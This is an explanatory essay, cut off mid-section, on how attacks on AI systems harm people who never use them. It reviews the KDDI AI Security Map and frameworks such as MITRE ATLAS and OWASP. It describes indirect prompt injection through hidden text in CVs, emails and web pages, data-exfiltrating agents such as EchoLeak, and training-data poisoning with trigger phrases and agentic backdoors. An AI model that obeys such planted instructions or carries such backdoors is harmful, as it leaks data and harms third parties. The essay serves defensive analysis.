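# How attacks on AI systems harm people who never use them

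## System properties, attacks and the people affected

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Companies build chatbots, search tools and office assistants on these models. They also build agents, in which a model uses tools over several steps, for example to run code or send email. Like other software, these systems can be attacked, and an attack can harm people who did not choose to use them, such as a newspaper reader or job applicant who has never heard of the model.

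This kind of harm happens through a chain of impacts, in which one causes or enables the next. The chain starts when a system loses a property it should have and ends with harm to a person, an organisation or society at large.

### What an attack can take away

Information security traditionally rests on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Map*, define all three for AI and add six further properties, of which accuracy and controllability matter most here. In everyday terms:

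- Confidentiality: unauthorised people cannot get at the system's data or its models. A pharmacy's chatbot loses this property if a stranger can make it recite another customer's prescriptions.
- Integrity: nobody has tampered with the model and its algorithms, and its outputs are as expected. A bank's assistant lacks integrity if someone has secretly altered it to favour one investment fund.
- Availability: the system works when people need it. An airline's chatbot that goes down on the morning of a storm fails on this count.
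- Accuracy: the system is correct often enough for its purpose. An app that identifies nine mushrooms out of ten may satisfy a photographer, but not someone who is picking dinner.
- Controllability: the system stays under its administrators' control and does not disturb other systems. A scheduling assistant has escaped control if, asked to move one meeting, it cancels everybody's.

The definition of integrity is broad enough to cover attacks that leave the model's files unchanged. In many attacks on language models, the attacker only feeds the model a misleading text, and integrity fails because the output is no longer what the operator expects. Accuracy can fail without an attacker, as when a model has learned from out-of-date maps. A model with a hidden flaw may still answer nearly every question correctly, so a good accuracy score does not prove that its integrity is intact.

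### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email from a customer. The software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and the email into one text. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then calculates a likely next token from everything so far, adds it, and repeats. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only a next token.

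AI systems are useful partly because they follow instructions written in ordinary language. But as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, models will follow instructions from anybody whose text reaches them. If a customer's email contains an order addressed to the assistant, the assistant may carry it out.

SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form that expects, say, a surname. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query before adding the visitor's text, so that the database cannot read that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not carry over to language models. A program can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data,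 but natural language has no such grammar, and models are trained to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers do label which parts of the text come from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web browser, and the model is supposed to give each part a different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels govern how a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to an ordinary conversation about gardening. For the passages containing the model's own reasoning, the classifier assigned an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning. The figure was 83% with all labels removed and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation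 as the user's words, so the style of the text affected the model's internal representation more than the label did. The gardening test used a single model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others.

This helps to explain the judgement in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that separators, role labels and written warnings are worthwhile engineering but do not create a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that maps instructions and data into the same internal space without an enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out prevention in a model with a different architecture, and it does not establish how often attacks succeed, which has to be measured in laboratory tests.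 *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separation as an open research problem and notes that it may not be attainable.

For now, much of the practical advice is to limit what a deceived model can do. David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model. One rule is that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger.

### Prompt injection and data poisoning

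Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows text from its input as if it were an instruction. Willison coined the term in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. The attack can be direct or indirect, depending on who the attacker is. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the attacker in a direct injection is the system's primary user, who types the hostile text. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in a web page, an email or a file, and the model reads it while serving someone else, who is often the victim.

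David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without any access to the recruiter's system.

The indirect form entered the research literature in February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named and demonstrated it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, most work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Search engines and office software were just beginning to feed outside documents to models, and Greshake and colleagues argued that this blurred the line between data and instructions. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to the human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. The possible consequences they listed extended well beyond the user and included disinformation,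 fraud, and messages that spread between email assistants like a computer worm.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from so that the model later misbehaves, possibly for everyone who uses it. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, uses a separate term, knowledge poisoning, for corrupting the reference material that a finished model looks up. The guide links prompt injection to losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but links knowledge poisoning only to loss of integrity.

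In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. At every size, 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase while behaving normally otherwise; 100 documents were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Gibberish is a fairly mild effect, though, and when the team tested a different hidden behaviour, further training on clean data slowly weakened it.

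An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of doing this through website comment sections, which are open to almost anybody. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. When they replaced those comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5% of the survivors passed the filters that developers use to clean their data. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection (0.067%). To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

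The whole exercise was simulated because posting poisoned text on live sites could have hurt real people. Even if poisoned text gets into the training data, it may have little effect on the finished assistant. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised the model's preference for the attacker's favoured brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. However, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned text could lead an agent to run an attacker's command even when the agent was later built on clean data. The effect grew with model size among the models they tested, which had up to 4 billion parameters.

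### Compromise, abuse and false content

A compromise is the loss of a system property through an attack or a failure, whereas abuse is harmful use of a system whose properties are all intact. Kato and colleagues give the example of a criminal who has a language model write malware. The model has not been compromised, and the criminal benefits because it is accurate and available. Protecting the model's integrity better would not help the victims, so it makes sense to keep their losses separate from losses that began with an attack on AI.

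Some cases fall between compromise and abuse. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, but a user may get round the refusals with a carefully worded prompt, known as a jailbreak. If the user then gets the model to write malware, the jailbreak is a compromise that makes the abuse possible. NIST puts jailbreaks under a separate goal, "misuse enablement", alongside attacks on availability, integrity and privacy.

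Disinformation is false content that someone makes or spreads to deceive, while misinformation is false content made or spread without that intent. If an attacker makes a chatbot announce a product recall that never happened, the announcement is disinformation. Someone who believes the announcement and passes it on is spreading misinformation. A false recall notice that a chatbot generates with no attacker involved is also misinformation.

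### Users, non-users, society and providers

Kato and colleagues sort the people and organisations that an attack can hurt into four groups. Consumers, or users, use AI or AI systems, and non-consumers, or non-users, do not. Society is a group made up of many people and organisations, and AI system providers offer systems that use AI.

A non-user here is a person or organisation that does not use the compromised system, even if they use other AI systems. This is more useful than reading the definition of a non-consumer literally, which would cover only people who use no AI at all and leave out most of the interesting cases.

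A woman might talk to her bank's chatbot every week. The bank also uses a separate model to read loan applications, and only its staff can operate it. If an attacker manipulates the loan model, she is a non-user of the component that failed, even though she uses the chatbot. She probably does not know that the loan model exists. She cannot check its output or switch it off, and if it rejects her application, she may never learn why.

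### Five routes to a non-user

A compromised AI system can harm non-users in at least five ways, and a single attack may involve several of them. The examples here are hypothetical.

An attack on an AI system can harm people who never use it by changing the content they see. For example, a local news site uses a model to summarise planning documents, and someone hides an instruction in one of the files. The published summary falsely reports that a primary school is to close. Parents who have never used the model read the story, and some of them move their children. The harm depends on people seeing the story and believing it.

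Attacks can also harm people through decisions made about them, even if those people never read or believe anything false. Suppose a letting agent uses a model to rank applications for a flat. One applicant hides an instruction to the model in a reference letter and is ranked first, and a nurse with better references is rejected. In the recruiter's CV example, too, each candidate who cheats may take an interview from an honest one.

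Attacks can also harm people in a third way, by exposing data that others hold about them. For example, an accountant might connect an AI assistant to the firm's email. An attacker could then email the firm an instruction to forward clients' tax returns to an outside address. If the assistant follows it, the attacker obtains the tax returns of clients who never used the assistant. According to Willison, such a theft is possible when an assistant can access private data, is exposed to text from untrusted sources, and can send information out.

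People also rely on software and services that others build with AI. For example, a programmer at a ticketing company could let a coding agent read a public web page containing text that leads the agent to add a harmful component to the company's software. Weeks later, that component could stop the ticket machines at a railway station from working and cause a traveller to miss a train, even though neither the traveller nor the railway used the agent.

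The last route is through prices and the wider economy. For example, attackers might trick the AI purchasing agents of several food wholesalers into placing bogus orders. The wholesalers lose money, their insurer raises premiums, and a café that doesn't use AI pays more for flour. Bad harvests and fuel costs also affect flour prices, so the café's owner would find it very hard to show that the attack contributed to the increase.

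## The AI Security Map

The AI Security Map is a set of tables that connects attacks on AI systems to the harms they can cause outside those systems. Hiroya Kato, Kentaro Kita, Kento Hasegawa and Seira Hidano of KDDI Research, part of the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI, published it in August 2025. A typical row lists one harm, the attacks or other events that can cause it, some defences, and the other parts of the map it connects to. Readers can follow these connections from row to row to trace an attack to its possible victims.

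Most of the many surveys of AI security available by 2025 classify attacks and defences, or cover a single property such as privacy or a single field such as self-driving cars. Kato and colleagues object that these surveys don't show what each attack does to people in the real world. Some papers do discuss social harm, but they don't trace its further effects. The attack guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, for instance, describes harm to people through brief examples, such as a leak of training data from a medical system that violates patients' privacy, or abnormal output in a self-driving car that can cause a life-threatening accident. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way to assess AI risks by their effects on people, finds a similar gap in ATT&CK and ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of attack techniques from the US non-profit MITRE, neither of which records which groups of people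 get hurt.

### How the researchers built the map

The researchers worked by hand at every step, starting with published papers on attacks that compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. They then worked out which other properties of an AI system suffer when one of these three fails. Finally, they considered what each failure could mean for people outside the system, drawing on both existing papers and the harms they had already listed.

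The tables include citations for many of the attacks and defences, but not for the links between properties and harms. When a row connects lost accuracy to physical harm, for example, a reader cannot tell whether the link comes from a documented accident, a laboratory test or the researchers' judgement.

The work is part of a project funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency's K Program. Hidano leads the project and describes its first results in *Systematization of Knowledge and Technologies for Safe and Secure AI Utilization*, the annual report for fiscal 2024. According to the report, the team surveyed guidelines as well as papers, and planned to survey users to check whether the map and the team's other material were valid. The August 2025 paper contains no results from such surveys.

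The map was public some months before the paper came out. On 26 March 2025 the company put it on a new website, the AI Security Portal, described in KDDI's *Launch of 'AI Security Portal' Utilizing New Classification Technology by LLM* (2025). The site also offers explanatory articles, news, links and a literature database. Software collects new papers and other documents from the web, and a language model sorts them by subject after seeing only a few labelled examples. The model can create labels for new topics, so the team does not have to retrain a classifier each time one appears. The map has no such mechanism, but Kato and colleagues would like to automate the listing of harms too, because they doubt that people can keep up with the literature by hand without leaving things out.

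### Two halves and four groups

One half of the map, the "information system aspect", covers nine properties that an AI system should have. Five are confidentiality, integrity, availability, accuracy and controllability. The other four are explainability (the system can explain the basis of its output), output fairness (it is not biased towards particular people or groups), safety (it has mechanisms to prevent harm to life, body, property or mind) and trustworthiness (its output is reliable).

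Kato and colleagues list 13 harms to an AI system that loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Five involve confidentiality, such as leaks of training data or the system prompt. Four involve integrity and four involve availability. The other six properties have one harm each, such as "bias in the AI output" for output fairness.

The other half, the "external influence aspect", has 20 elements. Some are kinds of damage (physical, psychological, financial), some are things worth protecting (privacy, medical care, critical infrastructure, the economy), and some are harmful activities (cyber attacks, military use, disinformation). This mixture makes long chains possible, because an element can be a result in one row and a cause in another. For instance, disinformation results from a hijacked model and is also a cause of financial harm.

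The researchers attach 36 harms to these elements and divide them among the four affected groups:

| Group | Harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 12 | False information in an AI system's answers; a lost job opportunity because of biased output |
| Non-users | 13 | Leaked personal information; disinformation; financial harm |
| Society | 9 | Damage to medical care, critical infrastructure or the economy |
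| AI system providers | 2 | Lost reputation; financial harm |

The total of 36 harms includes repeats, and without them there are 31. Cyber attacks, military use and the creation of disinformation are listed in the same words under both non-users and society, and "unethical output or actions by AI" is listed under users, non-users and society. One of the 20 elements, plagiarism, has a definition but no harm of its own, and appears only as a cause of copyright violations.

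### Following a prompt injection through the tables

In a direct chain, the loss of a system property immediately harms someone. If a hospital's assistant reveals a patient's record to a stranger, the patient loses privacy as soon as confidentiality fails. Kato and colleagues expect direct chains to matter a good deal for non-users, since AI systems can hold information about huge numbers of people.

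In an indirect chain, an attack causes other harms outside the system before it leads to the final one. Suppose a financial news site uses a model to summarise company web pages. An attacker hides an instruction on one of those pages, and the site publishes a false report that a building society is about to freeze withdrawals. Savers who have never used the model read the report and rush to take their money out.

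In the map, this chain starts with integrity, where prompt injection is listed as a cause of "generation of harmful responses", one of the four integrity harms. The chain then moves to controllability, because the site's administrators did not intend the model to write what it wrote. The listed causes of lost controllability include direct and indirect prompt injection, backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) and ordinary cyber attacks. An attacker who has taken control can have the model write disinformation, which can manipulate the decisions of non-users. In the map, such manipulation falls under the "human-centric principle", which holds that people should use AI appropriately and for the benefit of humans.

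Kato and colleagues end their own worked example at about this point, with non-users who see the disinformation. In the building society case, the savers' decisions would also cost them money, perhaps in penalties for closing fixed-term accounts early. If enough savers left, the building society might have to cut its lending, and the damage would reach the local economy. It would be natural to extend the chain in that order, from manipulated decisions to financial harm and from there to the economy. The tables do not quite allow it:

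| Link | Present in the tables? |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection → loss of integrity | Yes |
| Loss of integrity → loss of controllability | Yes |
| Loss of controllability → disinformation | Yes |
| Disinformation → manipulated decisions by non-users | Yes |
| Manipulated decisions → financial harm to non-users | No |
| Financial harm to non-users → the economy | No |
| Disinformation → financial harm to non-users | Yes |
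| Disinformation → the economy | Yes |
| Manipulated decisions → the economy | Yes |

So the chain branches after disinformation. One branch leads directly to financial harm and ends there. Another leads to the economy, either directly or through manipulated decisions. Some losses fit the direct link from disinformation to financial harm. For example, the building society would have to pay staff to answer worried callers even if no savers withdrew any money.

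The missing link from manipulated decisions to financial harm looks like an oversight, since the table for users includes it. The omission matters to anyone using the map to prevent harm, because when a chain goes straight from disinformation to financial harm, it is easy to miss the chance to intervene between them. The savers lose nothing until they act on the false report, so a quick public denial or a waiting period for large withdrawals could still protect them.

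### Harm from a model that works as it should

Kato and colleagues also trace a chain for their malware example, in which a criminal abuses the accuracy and availability of an intact model. The tables contain every link in this chain. Abuse of these two properties leads to cyber attacks, which lead to financial harm for non-users and damage to the economy.

The row for cyber attacks includes a third property that criminals can abuse, explainability. A system that explains its workings well may also help attackers, so the researchers suggest looking for ways to give explanations that conceal information about the model. Accuracy and availability present the same difficulty. Making a model more accurate protects people from its mistakes but may also improve the malware that criminals write with it.

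Abuse of an AI system can take a while to hurt anyone. When a criminal uses a model to write malware, the harm comes later, when the criminal uses the malware to, for example, lock a dental practice out of its patient records and demand a ransom. By then the model's provider may have no way of knowing that its system played a part.

Compromise and abuse are harder to separate elsewhere in the table for non-users. The table gives at least one compromised property as a possible source for nine of its 13 harms. For three of those nine, cyber attacks, military use and disinformation, it gives abuse of an intact system as an alternative, so disinformation could result from either. Stealing confidential information with AI-written emails or AI-generated voices requires only abuse. The remaining three harms have no system property as a source. Two involve using AI, either to identify people from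 scattered pieces of information or to infer their character or preferences from their faces. The third is manipulated decisions, which follow from disinformation.

To counter abuse, the researchers advise looking beyond defences built for AI and considering zero-trust security, in which a computer network grants nothing to a user, device or program merely because it is already inside. Every request has to be authorised. This makes sense for the dental practice, which has no influence over the model that wrote the malware but can limit what a malicious program reaches on its own computers. Kato and colleagues do not work out what such a defence would look like. It also would do little for the savers, who were deceived by a news report and made genuine withdrawals. For manipulated decisions by non-users, the table's recommendations are to protect the model's integrity, counter disinformation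 and keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who oversees what the system does. Only the news site and its supplier could apply most of these measures.

### Why integrity affects the other six properties

In the map, integrity is a source of harm for all six properties outside the traditional three, while confidentiality and availability are sources of harm for none of them. Kato and colleagues conclude that integrity is the most influential property inside the system, and that protecting it is extremely difficult but essential.

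How the damage would spread is often easy to see. If someone tampers with a bank's lending model, it may make more mistakes (accuracy), give lower scores to applicants from one district (output fairness) or do things the bank never intended (controllability). In a medical device, unexpected behaviour may injure a patient (safety). The researchers reason that a model that no longer returns the expected results also cannot properly explain them (explainability). Without a usable explanation, people find it harder to judge whether the output is reliable, so trustworthiness is the only one of the six with two sources, integrity and explainability.

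But integrity also covers so much because its definition requires outputs to be as expected, and nearly any fault in a model's output violates that requirement. The tables list integrity as the compromised property even for two problems that don't require an attacker: biased training data, which causes unfair output, and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up), which causes untrustworthy output.

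If integrity meant only the absence of tampering, a poisoned model would still lack it, because someone interfered with its training. But the news site's model would have integrity, because the attacker changed a web page, not the model. The example would then have to start at controllability.

This creates a problem for anyone who reads the links as a sequence of events. When the model writes the false report about the building society, its output is unexpected, wrong, and not what the administrators intended, so integrity, accuracy and controllability all fail in one event. An analyst who gave each link its own probability would count that event more than once. The three properties don't always fail together, though. For example, a model with a hidden flaw can still answer nearly every question correctly.

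The map also has no link from confidentiality to integrity, which is odd. An attacker who obtains a chatbot's system prompt knows which instructions to work around, so the leak could well help with a later prompt injection. In the map, a leaked system prompt affects only the provider's reputation.

### Where the tables disagree

The tables for system properties list the outside elements that each failure can affect, and the tables for affected groups list the sources of each harm. Both sets of tables should show the same links, but they don't for financial harm.

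If we start from the system, the map shows that financial harm can follow from the loss of availability, explainability, safety, accuracy or controllability. If we start from non-users, it shows financial harm coming only from cyber attacks, disinformation and the loss of safety.

Suppose a hotel's AI purchasing agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and cancels the hotel's standing order with a small laundry. The laundry, which does not use AI, loses its biggest customer. The case involves no disinformation, and the map's "cyber attack" element covers attacks that people carry out using AI. A security manager at the hotel who looks up controllability will find a link to financial harm, but a consumer group that looks up financial harm to non-users will find no link to controllability. The group might still find the case under safety, since the definition of safety covers harm to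 property, but few people would think to look there.

The tables might not contradict each other. Users, non-users and providers share the single element "financial impact", and the tables for system properties do not specify whose money is at stake. The links from accuracy and controllability might therefore refer only to the losses of users and providers, but then nobody could use those tables to trace harm to a non-user. The tables also disagree in the opposite direction. Integrity and output fairness are among the sources of financial harm to users, but the tables for system properties connect neither of them to financial impact.

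A more serious gap concerns decisions that other people make with AI. "Loss of job or life opportunities due to biased AI output" appears only in the table for users. But a job applicant, like the bank customer whose loan application a model reads, is usually a non-user of the model that screens them. The table for non-users has no row for a lost job, loan or flat, and its row on manipulated decisions covers choices that non-users make themselves. The table lists unfair output only as a source of psychological harm.

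The same table omits false content that a model produces without an attack. Kato and colleagues write that the spread of misinformation can harm non-users, but the table lists misinformation only under users. If a newspaper printed such content, the table would have no entry for the harm to the newspaper's readers.

The researchers could fix most of these faults in the first version by adding rows and links. Until they do, a missing link is weak evidence that a harm cannot happen.

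### What a link can and cannot tell

The presence of a link also has limits, since it means only that one thing can lead to another. The link looks the same however often this happens and however severe the harm is. Kato and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of each impact is not yet clear, and they want future work to quantify the risks, which may depend on both the group and the chain.

The AI Security Map sometimes treats the number of entries as a measure of risk. It lists five harms under confidentiality and four each under integrity and availability, and infers that attackers tend to target confidentiality first. It also notes that the larger number fits with how actively researchers study privacy, which may fully explain the difference. The difference is also only one entry, so merging two similar kinds of leak could remove it.

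The researchers apply the same reasoning to medical care and critical infrastructure. Eight of the nine system properties are possible sources of harm to each, so they conclude that impacts in these fields are "more likely to occur". However, the number of ways something can go wrong is weak evidence of how often it does. A hospital may be exposed to eight kinds of failure and guard carefully against all of them, while a careless online shop with only one weakness may suffer from it every week.

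Privacy has four rows in the table for non-users, which the researchers take as a sign of high risk to people who do not use AI. Only one of the four, the leak of personal information from an AI system, starts with the compromise of that system. The other three describe people using AI to spy on or deceive others. These harms may well be common and serious, but better protection for AI systems would not prevent them.

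A single row can also cover very different experiences. Financial harm to non-users includes both the café owner who pays slightly more for flour and the pensioner who loses a lifetime's savings. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) argues that researchers in the field constantly invoke harm but rarely define it precisely, and that no agreed list of harms exists, which makes careful assessment practically impossible. The map does provide a list, but its entries for harms to non-users are often as short as "financial harm to non-consumers caused by AI".

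Kato and colleagues themselves call the groups relatively broad. Users, for example, may include managers who decide to buy a system and developers who build on it, and the two need different information. The non-user group is also broad, since a saver, a job applicant and a railway all belong to it but face different dangers and have different means of protecting themselves.

The researchers also say that the security of AI agents still has to be mapped. This gap considerably limits the map's use for tracing harm to non-users. In the existing chain, disinformation causes harm only after somebody reads and believes it, whereas the hotel's purchasing agent could cancel the laundry's order without persuading anyone. Controllability comes closest to covering such cases because it includes a system's effects on other systems, but the map has no chain in which one compromised agent misleads another.

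### Trying the map out

The paper describes one small trial, in which Kato and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a list of harms from the map and a news article about criminals misusing AI for cyber attacks. They asked the model to pick out the harms that the article explicitly stated and to leave out any that might only happen in future. The idea was that a manager with no security expertise could use the map this way to understand the news.

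GPT-4.1 returned harms relating to integrity, availability, trustworthiness and accuracy inside the system, and to cyber attacks and the human-centric principle outside it. The researchers argue that the trial produced valuable information because the human-centric principle is a less obvious result than cyber attacks for an article on that subject.

That is a lot to conclude from one article. The researchers do not report comparing the result with a correct answer prepared in advance, a human reader's answer, or the output of a model working without the map. The model was told to report only what the article stated explicitly, so a harm that is not readily apparent could be a useful discovery or a failure to follow the instructions. The four properties inside the system may also be a mistake. In the map's own account of malware, the criminal succeeds because the model is accurate and available.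 An article about misuse might also describe damage to some AI system, but GPT-4.1 may have confused abuse with compromise, the distinction that the map should help people to make.

*AI Security Map: Linking AI vulnerabilities to real-world impact*, an article on the security news site Help Net Security, recommends the map for planning exercises, for questioning suppliers and for explaining AI risks to company boards. The article also repeats, as guidance for heads of security, that confidentiality is often the first target of attacks, a claim based on a count of five rows against four.

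Kat Traxler of the security company Vectra AI, who commented on the map for the article, agreed that AI systems can cause harm even when they work as intended. She advised companies to use commercial models rather than build large ones of their own, arguing that this passes much of the responsibility for explainability and fairness to large providers, which are better placed to handle it. This may be sensible for the company, but it does not remove the danger of prompt injection, because commercial models also process text from strangers.

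Melissa Ruzzi of AppOmni suggested that a company should first record who uses its AI system and what its answers are about, such as medicine or the weather, and then trace where the data comes from and how it is combined. Tracing the data could reveal non-users whose records the system holds. But her list of people to record consists of employees, business customers and members of the public who use the system, so it would omit the savers, the laundry and the rejected job applicant.

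## Other maps, and how to estimate a whole chain

Most other frameworks stop earlier in the chain than the AI Security Map does, so anyone who uses one to record an attack will leave out what happens later. A good test case is the hotel's purchasing agent, which follows a hidden instruction on a web page and cancels the laundry's order.

### Where each framework stops

The guide from AISI Japan traces attacks only as far as their effects on the AI system, and mentions people only in its two opening examples, about medical data and self-driving cars. Its second edition, from April 2026, matches 12 types of attack with 15 effects, such as leaked training data or a chatbot that refuses legitimate requests. Prompt injection can cause nine of the 15, more than any other attack. The guide also lists what an attacker must be able to do, such as place text in documents that the system looks up.

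This narrow scope makes the guide easier to use. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) explain in *Securing AI Systems*, an extended version of the first edition, that they sort attacks by technical method because other ways of sorting produce duplicates. NIST's scheme also sorts by type of system and by the attacker's objective, and it gives one attack, model poisoning, three identifiers.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has an entry called "External Harms" for cases where attackers use their access to a system to cause harm outside it. Its five subtypes are financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, user harm and theft of AI intellectual property. MITRE says the harm may fall on the organisation, its users or the general public.

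The laundry doesn't fit any of these groups. It isn't the organisation that was attacked, it doesn't use the agent, and one small firm isn't the general public. "Financial harm" is a poor fit too, because MITRE defines it as a loss through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to hand over money, whereas the laundry lost a customer. An individual non-user would be easier to place, because "user harm" covers harm to individual victims of an attack and its definition doesn't require them to have used the system.

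ATLAS also labels each entry by maturity, from "feasible" through "demonstrated" to "realized". Financial, societal and user harm are all labeled "realized", while indirect prompt injection is labeled "demonstrated". But each label applies to a single entry, so even if both ends of a chain were labeled "realized", this would not establish that one had ever led to the other.

OWASP, an international organisation best known for its list of common web security risks, published a similar list for AI agents in December 2025. The eighth of its ten categories is "cascading failures", which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes as false signals that spread through automated pipelines with growing impact. According to SC World, a security news site, the symptoms OWASP gives are rapid spread, spread between separate customers of the same service,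 and feedback loops that repeatedly trigger unsafe actions.

The hotel's case would become a cascade if its other agents reacted to the shortage of clean sheets by closing rooms and cancelling guests' bookings. The security company Adversa AI argues that such failures are harder to contain than ordinary software faults, because agents delegate work without a person checking each step and one agent's bad output becomes the next one's input. This is plausible, but OWASP's launch post offers little evidence for it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks are not theoretical and name an example for each of six, but none for cascading failures.

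Inside a single agent, one risk can also set off another. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and arranges seven risks in order. An agent that reads from many untrusted sources gives attackers more ways in, so the model is more likely to follow the wrong instruction, let data flow where it shouldn't or act on something it has made up. Any of these can end in leaked data, unauthorised actions or wasted resources. The paper's example is EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company email caused an agent to send sensitive data to the attacker's server without any action by the user.

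Kim and colleagues also connect these risks to design choices. Connecting an agent to more outside sources gives attackers more ways in, and the consequences of an attack are worse when the agent has more access and more powers. If a hotel let its agent draft cancellations but not send them, the agent would still be open to the injection, but the laundry would lose its order only if a member of staff approved the draft.

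*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for agents, classifies entry points and impacts separately. It defines five entry points, such as untrusted web content and corrupted memory, and seven kinds of impact, such as data leaks and unauthorised transactions, which give 35 combinations. An entry point can lead to several impacts, and different entry points can lead to the same one. One entry point, an ambiguous request that the agent interprets wrongly, involves no attacker.

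The suite has 496 tasks, 181 of which use indirect prompt injection. Agents work with real tools in a sealed test environment, and the researchers check what changed there rather than relying on the agent's reply. They score the safety of the outcome, the agent's awareness of the attack and its usefulness separately, because an agent that avoids harm without noticing the attack could easily fail the next time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tasks in each part of the grid reflects the suite's design, not how common each attack is in the world. Because the environment is sealed, a task can show that an agent sent a fraudulent message, but not whether anyone would have believed it.

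This is roughly what each framework would record about the hotel:

| Framework | Entries that fit the attack | Where the record ends |
|---|---|---|
| AISI Japan | Prompt injection through reference data; system compromise | The hotel's system |
| MITRE | Indirect prompt injection; misuse of an agent's tools; external harm | Harm outside the system, in broad categories |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Hijacked goal; tool misuse; cascading failure if other systems react | The last automated system affected |
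| Kim and colleagues | Untrusted source, then wrong instruction followed, then unauthorised action | The agent's action |
| Li and colleagues | Untrusted external content, combined with financial and transactional risk | The cancelled order |

Suppose the hotel notices the mistake after a month, repairs the agent and places the order again. A record that ends at the AI system would show the incident as over, but by then the laundry may have laid off two people. The record would look the same if the agent had cancelled an order for light bulbs from a national wholesaler, which would barely notice. It would also omit protections outside the system, such as a contract that requires a month's notice or the laundry's habit of phoning to confirm cancellations.

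A broader framework doesn't necessarily fill this gap. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares its framework with ATLAS and the NIST and OWASP frameworks on seven points, including supply chains and systems with several agents, and gives its own a "Yes" on all seven. The Cisco framework includes a group of "downstream threats and impact risks", but none of the seven points covers whether a framework identifies who gets hurt.

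### From a named risk to a measured one

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk exist and that almost all of them only list risks. The paper, from the AI auditing company Eticas, takes one risk, the leaking of personal information, from its definition to a grade. Its measurements come from published test results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The test put an email address into the text the model was working from and checked whether the model would reveal it.

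GPT-4-0314 never revealed such an address when the prompt contained no example of a model doing so. It revealed the address in 51% of trials with one example and in 84% with three. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the model on its worst result, which gives it an E, the lowest grade. The three figures average 45%, which doesn't describe the model's behaviour under any of the conditions. So a single "leak rate" means little without a description of how hard the attacker tried.

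Even this measurement ends when the model reveals the address. It doesn't cover the later links in the chain, such as whether the owner receives a fraudulent email, believes it and loses money.

### Multiplying the links

To estimate a whole chain, we can divide it into four links:

1. The attack takes hold, so the system does something its operator did not intend.
2. The system produces harmful output or takes a harmful action.
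3. The output or action reaches a non-user.
4. The non-user suffers harm as a result.

The chance that one attempt harms a particular person is the product of four conditional probabilities. Each is the chance of one link given that all the earlier ones have happened:

P(harm) = P(takes hold) × P(harmful output, given that it takes hold) × P(reaches a non-user, given harmful output) × P(harm follows, given that it reaches them)

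This rule is exact even when the links are not independent, but the resulting estimate can be wrong because researchers rarely measure all four links in the same study. One team may measure how often an attack works on a certain model, and another may measure how often people believe false articles from another source. Multiplying the two results assumes that readers would react the same way to whatever the compromised model writes.

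The last link should also include only harm that would not have happened anyway. Some savers close their accounts every week, so the false report about their building society did not cause every closure that followed it.

To get from the chance of harm to its expected size, meaning the average over many repetitions, we multiply by three more numbers:

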